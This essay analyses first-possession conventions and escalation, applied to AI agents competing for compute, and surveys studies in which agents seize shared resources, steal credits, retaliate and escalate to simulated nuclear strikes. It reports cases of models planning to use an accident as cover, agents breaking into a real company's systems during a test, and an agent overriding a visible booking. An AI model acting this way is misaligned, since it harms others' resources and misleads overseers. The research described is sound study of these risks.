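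Native Californians had been there long before any of the miners, but being first did not protect them. Settlers and militias killed thousands and drove many others from their land. The miners applied their rules mainly to people they accepted as possible claimants, and eight of the 52 codes also restricted foreign miners. A convention that keeps the peace within a group can therefore coexist with extreme violence against outsiders.

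### Building early to keep rivals out

Companies can also try to prevent a contest by moving first. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that an established company might build more capacity than it needs, so that it could flood the market if a rival entered. Avinash Dixit pointed out in 1980 that flooding the market after a rival has entered may hurt the established company too, and that the rival can foresee this. Extra capacity therefore deters entry only if the company would want to use it after entry.

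Suppose an established company and a newcomer can sell the same product, and its price is 12 minus the total amount sold. Each unit of capacity costs 3 to build and nothing to run, and the newcomer must also pay 6 to enter. If both companies build at the same time, each sells 3 units and earns 9, so the newcomer enters and keeps 3 after paying its entry cost. If the established company has already built 5 units, it will use all of them even if the newcomer enters, because running them is free. The newcomer's best response is then to sell 2 units, which would earn it 4, less than the entry cost of 6, so it stays out.

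The established company then earns 20, compared with 9 if it had let the newcomer in. Building 8 units would not be a stronger deterrent, because the company would still use only 5 of them against the newcomer. The strategy also depends on the capacity being hard to resell. If the company could get its money back at any time, it would have the same reason as the newcomer to cut its output.

Such deterrence seems to be uncommon. Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, studied 38 chemical product industries and found that established companies rarely built excess capacity to keep others out. Newcomers and established companies generally invested in similar ways. These results count more against Spence's theory than against Dixit's. In the example above, the established company uses all 5 of its units, so someone looking for idle plants would find none.

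How established companies respond after a newcomer enters is perhaps more relevant to escalation. *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987) found that in highly concentrated industries, established companies invested more after a newcomer arrived but less when another established company expanded. They seem to have resisted growth by outsiders and tolerated it from rivals they already knew. Lieberman found no such difference in less concentrated industries.

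### Races for what nobody owns yet

If people can own a resource only by taking it, the prospect of being first can cause a wasteful race. Umbeck explains this with a model by the economist Steven Cheung. Suppose n miners on a piece of land each dig up 10 − n ounces of gold, and each could earn the equivalent of 4 ounces elsewhere. With three miners, the land yields 21 ounces, 9 more than they could earn elsewhere. But if nobody can keep others out, miners keep arriving until there are six, each digging up 4 ounces. The last three add only 3 ounces in total and give up the 12 they could earn elsewhere, so the gain of 9 disappears.

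This can happen without violence. Before miners had exclusive claims, they spied on each other and rushed to any rich spot, and observers often saw four or five men digging within a circle six feet across.

Oil is the standard example. Under the American rule of capture, landowners own whatever oil comes up through their wells, even if it flowed from under a neighbour's land. The neighbour has no claim to the lost oil and can only drill their own wells. In 1907 Pennsylvania's highest court told landowners in this position to "go and do likewise". Each landowner therefore has a reason to drill early and pump fast, although this wastes the underground pressure that pushes oil to the surface and can leave much of the oil out of reach.

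After the East Texas oil field was discovered in 1930, landowners and companies drilled more than a thousand wells within a year, and the price of oil collapsed. In August 1931 the governor of Texas sent in the National Guard to shut the field down. States later limited how much each well could produce, and owners sometimes agreed to run a whole field as one operation. The rule of capture made it clear who owned each barrel, which removed one reason for neighbours to fight, but it also rewarded the rapid drilling that eventually led the governor to send in soldiers. Large losses can therefore occur even when retaliation is rare.

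### Compute, accounts and network access

Alder and Birch could each claim to have been first, because Birch booked the processors first but Alder's agent was the first to use them. California's miners had a similar problem. Clay and Wright report that a claim at first meant a hole in the ground, and that treating it as an area of land became standard only in 1849. In a data centre, the booking system should settle who was first, and it is a far better record than a wooden stake. But an agent that checks only whether processors are busy will think that booked but idle ones are free, and like the newcomer, it will wrongly believe it was first.

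A data centre can also let people use idle capacity without letting them keep it. Some cloud companies rent out spare processors cheaply but can take them back at short notice, usually two minutes in Amazon's case. Under such terms, Alder's agent could have worked all weekend and Birch would still have had its processors on Monday.

The harder condition to meet is that agents must stand to lose more from fighting than the prize is worth. One program can end another's session with a single command. Criminals who break into servers to mine cryptocurrency often use software that looks for rival mining programs and shuts them down. Neither side has any right to the server, and the loser risks little except its place on that machine, so neither has a reason to respect whoever got there first. A data centre could penalise fighting by suspending any customer that evicts another without permission.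 This would discourage Birch's agent from retaking the block by itself, but the data centre would then have to handle Birch's complaint quickly.

Providers usually have a register of who opened each account. But an agent with a stolen password looks much like the owner, and if it changes the password, it becomes the apparent holder, so a provider that protected the current user would protect the thief. A register can allow for this kind of problem. The first person to register an internet domain name normally keeps it, but since 1999 a standard procedure has let trademark owners recover names that others registered in bad faith.

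Secret access to a network meets neither condition well. An intruder hides its presence, so a second intruder may not know that anyone was there first, and both could be inside without interfering with each other. Some intruders do exclude others. In January 2020 the security company FireEye described one that removed other people's malicious software from Citrix network devices and blocked further attacks, while keeping a way in for itself. This made its access more secure against rivals, but the devices' owners still had good reason to remove it.

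People may also see copying differently from taking. Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants created things that others could copy. Participants who had never had intellectual property protection in the experiment did not call copying theft. Companies that are used to such protection probably would, so the result is better evidence of how norms develop than of how Hugging Face would view the copying of its private data.

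There is little evidence on whether AI agents respect possession outside experiments, including when several of them draw on the same pool of resources. The agent that was trying to book a gym class didn't respect it, although the place was visibly taken and the gym had a list of who held it. Agents built on language models have learned from much human writing about queues and ownership, so they probably know the convention, but they may not follow it when training has rewarded them for finishing the task.

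The convention is also weak against an agent that ignores its principal's losses. Even if Alder would lose far more in a fight than the processors are worth, such an agent considers only that respecting Birch's booking would delay its job. A booking system that doesn't allow the session to be extended would protect Birch, provided the agent can't find a way around it.

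## How AI systems behave when they take and when others take from them

When no booking system prevents an agent from taking a resource, the outcome depends on how the agent behaves. Researchers have studied this in games where AI systems can take from one another and in simulated crises where they lead or advise governments. The experiments offer evidence on whether AI systems seize resources first, whether they escalate when somebody takes from them, and whether they do either more than people would in the same game. Most of the direct evidence is about seizing first.

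### Apples and beams

In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of neural networks to play a simple game called Gathering. Two players collect apples, which grow back after a while, and each can fire a beam at the other. Two hits remove the other player for a set time. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other player lets the shooter collect apples alone.

The networks were rewarded only for collecting apples. They mostly left each other alone when apples grew back quickly, but learned to shoot each other more when apples were scarce. Larger networks also shot more, probably because chasing and aiming are harder to learn than collecting apples.

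Nobody instructed these networks to be hostile or trained them on human writing about theft or war. Scarcity and the ability to disable the other player were enough to produce hostile behavior. But both players were learning and shooting at the same time, so the number of shots doesn't show how many were first strikes and how many were retaliation.

### Overusing a shared pool

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim in 2024 to test whether language models could share a resource such as a lake of fish. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a pool that holds up to 100 units, from which every agent privately chooses how much to take in each round. What remains then doubles, up to 100 units, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. The game lasts at most 12 rounds. In the original version, the agents also talk between harvests.

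Five agents can each take 10 units per round from the shared pool forever. If each takes 11 instead, the pool holds 90, 70 and 30 units after the first three rounds, and the fourth harvest empties it. A group can therefore exhaust its pool even if nobody takes much more than a fair share.

Most groups used up their shared pool. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the best preserved the pool to the end in fewer than 54% of its runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking, so they look more like miscalculation than greed.

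*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests newer models in a successor to this game. In one version, the average time groups lasted ranged from 2.8 rounds (Qwen 3.5 Flash) to 10.8 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), and every model averaged fewer than two survivors. The success rates come in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests only five runs per model, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

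Overusing a shared pool is a seizure only if the other agents have a claim to what is left, for instance because the group agreed on quotas. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* changes the rules to give one agent a formal right to take everything remaining in the pool. Using that right isn't a seizure, but the setup could show whether the other agents accept a loss more readily when the rules allow it.

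These games also tend to use one model at a time. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives every agent in a GovSim team the same model, so that differences in ability don't produce leaders and followers. This makes the results easier to interpret, but they can't show what happens when a greedy model plays alongside a restrained one.

### Games that allow theft

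Some simulations let agents take what another agent already holds. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), up to 60 agents looked for energy in a simulated landscape and could share it or attack each other. Over 1,000 steps, only agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved aggressively. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy.

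*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) gave agents a neutral prompt and varied how much power was available. When power was scarce, agents turned to a forbidden source once the shared one was empty. As in Gathering, scarcity brought out behaviour that might not have appeared in a test with plenty for everyone.

The rules of a simulation can make theft almost irresistible. In *Human Values Matter* (2026), an agent can try to seize everything another agent has, and its chance of success is

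σ(own resources − target's resources)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two equally rich agents each have a 50% chance, and an agent that is two units richer has an 88% chance. A failed attempt has no effect, while a successful one removes the target from the population. An agent that cared only about resources would therefore attack at every opportunity. Since a successful attack leaves nobody to respond, this world, like Gans's economy, is better for studying who takes than for studying whether taking leads to a fight.

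The simulation closest to the dispute between Alder and Birch is *Emergence World* (2026). Its agents earn "ComputeCredits" by contributing to a simulated city, and their instructions mention a tool for stealing one another's credits. The designers treat both the thefts and other agents' responses as something to observe.

According to Euronews (2026), the American company Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds with ten agents each for just over two weeks. One world mixed models from different developers. The rules forbade stealing, violence, deception and hoarding. Angelo (2026) reports in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that the world run by Claude had no crimes, while the agents in Grok's world committed about 180 and died out within four days.

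The contrast is large, but it is based on one world per model. Ten agents in the same world are not ten independent tests, because one early theft may provoke the next nine. The total count of crimes also combines first thefts with retaliation and includes acts that took nothing from anyone. An agent that is told about a theft tool may also take this as a hint to use it.

Experiments have directly tested whether AI models seize resources first. Models differ, even in the same circumstances, and scarcity seems to make seizure more likely. The experiments don't establish a single rate for AI agents in general.

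### Hitting back

Evidence on how models respond to a loss comes mainly from simpler games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Elif Akata and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 cooperated until the other player betrayed it once, and then never cooperated again. Each of its betrayals was no worse than the other player's, but its response as a whole was an escalation because it answered a single betrayal with one in every later round.

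Other models are more forgiving. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of this game in 2025 and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who betrayed them, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores.

Punishing others at one's own expense more closely resembles escalation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* summarises a 2025 experiment called SanctSim, in which models could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish those that didn't. Models trained to reason at length tended to contribute less and to avoid paying for punishment. Such a model might let a seizure pass because retaliation brings it no benefit, rather than out of goodwill.

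*The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) instead instructs one agent to take 25 units every month and to threaten to empty the pool if anyone objects. Under GovSim's rules with five agents, the other four could sustain the pool by giving way and taking 6 units each. Because the first agent is also instructed to escalate when challenged, only the other agents' choices are evidence of what models tend to do.

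None of these experiments randomly assigns whether a model has something taken from it and then lets the model choose between giving way, taking the thing back and doing something worse. *Emergence World* could be adapted to do this. A scripted agent would steal credits from the target in a randomly chosen half of the runs and only quarrel with it in the other half. The difference in how often the target escalated would estimate P(E | S, X) − P(E | no S, X), which is needed to judge whether taking resources "reliably" leads to escalation.

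### Simulated crises between states

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Five models each played three scenarios, which began with neutral conditions, an invasion or a cyberattack, with ten runs each. All five escalated early on, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

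The invasion scenario comes close to testing how models respond to a seizure. But the models escalated at a high rate both in that scenario and in the neutral one, where nobody had taken anything, so the invasion can't fully explain the escalation.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London has since run a much more detailed simulation, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Each game had two nuclear-armed states, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

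Every turn, both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and the last ten from talk of nuclear weapons to the destruction of the other side's cities. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Each side also announced an intended action, which didn't have to match the one it took.

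| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 (tactical nuclear strike) or higher | Games in which it reached 850 (threat to cities) or higher | Games in which it reached 1,000 (strategic nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

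The win columns leave out the games that models played against themselves.

Opponents seldom backed down after a threat. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, and the opponent chose a less severe action on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). After the other 208 (73%), it stayed at the same level or went higher. Payne concludes that threats more often provoke counter-escalation than compliance, but the 73% includes opponents that carried on as before. GPT-5.2 also made 241 of the 285 threats and often didn't follow through, so the figure largely reflects how opponents responded to one model whose threats were unreliable. To tell whether the threats had any effect, we would also need to know how often opponents stepped down when nobody had threatened them.

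Nuclear action was no more effective at getting opponents to de-escalate. Payne reports in the main text that opponents de-escalated after 25% of moves at the nuclear level and 18% of moves at the level of a tactical strike or higher. An appendix gives the second figure as 14%, based on 28 cases.

In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they used was a return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times. When models became less aggressive, they reduced the violence but conceded nothing. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make it hard for models to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

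The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that acted more severely gains territory, and a large enough lead wins. A concession therefore loses ground unless the other side concedes even more, and deaths don't affect the final result. The scenarios also discourage concessions. In one, the models are told that backing down will drive allies away, and in another that the side that hesitates will be annihilated. A person who wanted to win this game would avoid concessions too. The rules don't force anyone to escalate, though, since GPT-5.2 held back in the games without a deadline and lost them.

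A side gains territory by climbing the escalation ladder, so taking and escalating are the same move. A model that climbs after losing territory may be retaliating or only trying to get it back, so the games can't show whether a seizure leads to more than an attempt to reverse it. They also don't show much of a first-mover advantage. The side that Payne designated as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If both sides were equally likely to win each game, the aggressor would win at least 10 of them 41% of the time.

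### What a deadline changed

Against other models, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games with a deadline and none without one. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. GPT-5.2 escalated to at least a tactical nuclear strike in every game with a deadline, but rarely did so in games without one.

One of these games was a contest for rare minerals, in which whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

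Payne acknowledges that the scenarios varied along with the deadlines, so time pressure alone may not explain the difference. But it is a plausible cause, and it matters for agents that do ordinary work. Alder's agent also had to finish by Monday. A developer who tested it only on jobs with no time limit might overestimate its caution.

Payne's game also included accidents. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a more severe one, and only that side knew about the replacement. That side was then in a position like Alder's, whose agent did something nobody had ordered. Two of the three strategic nuclear wars began when accidents raised GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the highest level of escalation.

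The side responsible didn't always want to correct the impression it had made. In private reasoning, Claude considered using an accident as cover for a deliberate move, and Gemini planned to use its frightening new reputation to keep territory. If people's agents reasoned the same way, an agent could exploit a mistake that its principal would rather disown.

The outcome also depended heavily on which models played each other. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold on the fourth turn and finished their game in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Many real agents may run on the same few models, so a tendency in one popular model could affect both sides of many disputes.

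### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) uses single questions instead of long games like Payne's. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. By changing the country in charge and adding sentences, they turned these into 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

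In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Every model chose actual use in less than 2% of its answers. Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model (58%), and also chose nuclear use most often (1.9%).

These figures show far less escalation than Payne's, partly because the two studies count differently. Payne counts a game if a model went that high even once, while the benchmark counts individual answers. Payne's appendix lists 28 turns at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, about 4% of all choices. Even if both sides also went that high on the last turn of every game, the share would be only 11%. The share also includes threats against cities, which rank above a tactical strike on the ladder even though nothing has been fired. The models in Payne's games still seem more aggressive,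 but by much less than the table suggests.

The models' choices on the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% of these prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real military doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by as much as 8 percentage points for DeepSeek, but the increase was significant for only three of the eight models.

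Other tests have found similar sensitivity. Jensen and colleagues cite one in which some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark with 400 scenarios in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. In the new benchmark, models were least ready to choose nuclear options for the United States, although the two tests measured different things.

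Such unstable answers are little help in predicting what a model will do on one occasion, but they can help estimate how often it will do something over many runs, and a company may run the same agent thousands of times. If the agent retaliates harshly after 2% of seizures, 200 seizures will produce about four harsh reprisals, even if each one is unpredictable.

### Models and people in the same game

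In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and people behave in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They had 214 national security experts play it in teams, then had models play simulated versions of those teams. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the models' responses can be more aggressive and that these responses shift when the scenario changes. Payne's own simulation and the new benchmark have no human players, so neither can show that models escalate more than people.

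In economic games, by contrast, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 was on average more cooperative and generous than people playing the same games. These included the prisoner's dilemma and several games about sharing money. A model can therefore be gentler than people when dividing money but harsher when playing a general, perhaps because it has learned how people in each role are supposed to behave.

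Neither comparison tests how people and models respond to a seizure. The preemptive strike game would be an easy place to start, because two experiments have already measured how often people strike (19% in one and nearly half in the other). But those experiments may be in a model's training data, so researchers would have to disguise the game.

### Play-acting and outdated models

A more basic objection is that a model playing a president faces no real consequences and may write what a president would do in a thriller. Payne's instructions describe one leader as cunning, dramatic and willing to take risks. Payne replies that the models behaved differently from one another under the same instructions, and that each kept its own style whichever side it played. This shows that the instructions didn't fully determine the models' behavior, but not that the models would have been as aggressive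 without them.

The objection has less force for agents that act through tools. A command has real effects even if an agent runs it because a character in its position would. An agent could also mistake a real network for an exercise and act as it would in a game. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test when they broke into the real company's systems.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real society of AI agents would need agents with their own objectives, shared rules, freedom to decide, and large numbers interacting over time, and that no existing system has all four. Two or three agents can't form coalitions or spread a panic, and agents that share a goal have little reason to fight. On this view, the simulations may miss both the worst outcomes and the ways a larger group could restrain an agent that takes from others.

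Developers have already replaced the three models Payne tested with newer ones, which could be more or less restrained. Some patterns seem to last, since Payne saw the same differences between developers' models here as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments. The figures are less likely to apply to the newer models.

### Making models less likely to escalate

Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could reduce escalation. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its output is, and tried adding short instructions. Each action had a score, from −2, for a step such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. They ran each version ten times.

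| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A fifty-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Making the model think about its own next step seems to have helped more than giving it general advice.

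Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. The reductions are large, but they don't establish that conclusion. Even with the best instruction, the countries escalated over the 14 days. Nuclear actions fell to zero, but with only ten runs, the true chance of one in a given run could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence limit. The test also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals.

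Similar instructions have worked in other games. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 became more forgiving when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. The same information is useful to an agent guarding Birch's processors, since many seizures by agents are probably accidents. Piatti and colleagues found that groups made a shared pool last longer when each agent considered what would happen if everyone took as much as it planned to.

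Training may also help. In Rivera's study, GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers. Payne suspects that this kind of training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, but can't confirm it from outside OpenAI. If Payne is right, the training raised GPT-5.2's threshold for escalating but did not prevent escalation.

Lee and colleagues suggest changing the rules instead of the agents. If agents working for rich users kept taking all the appointment slots, the platform could limit how many each may hold or give others priority. Such a limit works whatever model an agent runs on, provided the agent can't get around it.

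Restraint can also encourage others to take. Elbaum and Panter's experiment couldn't show this because they gave each instruction to all eight countries at once, but in Payne's games without a deadline, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would hold back and took ground from it safely. If Birch alone told its agent to de-escalate, other companies' agents might learn the same thing about Birch. Birch could instead tell its agent to take back exactly what it lost and then stop, but nobody appears to have tested that instruction.
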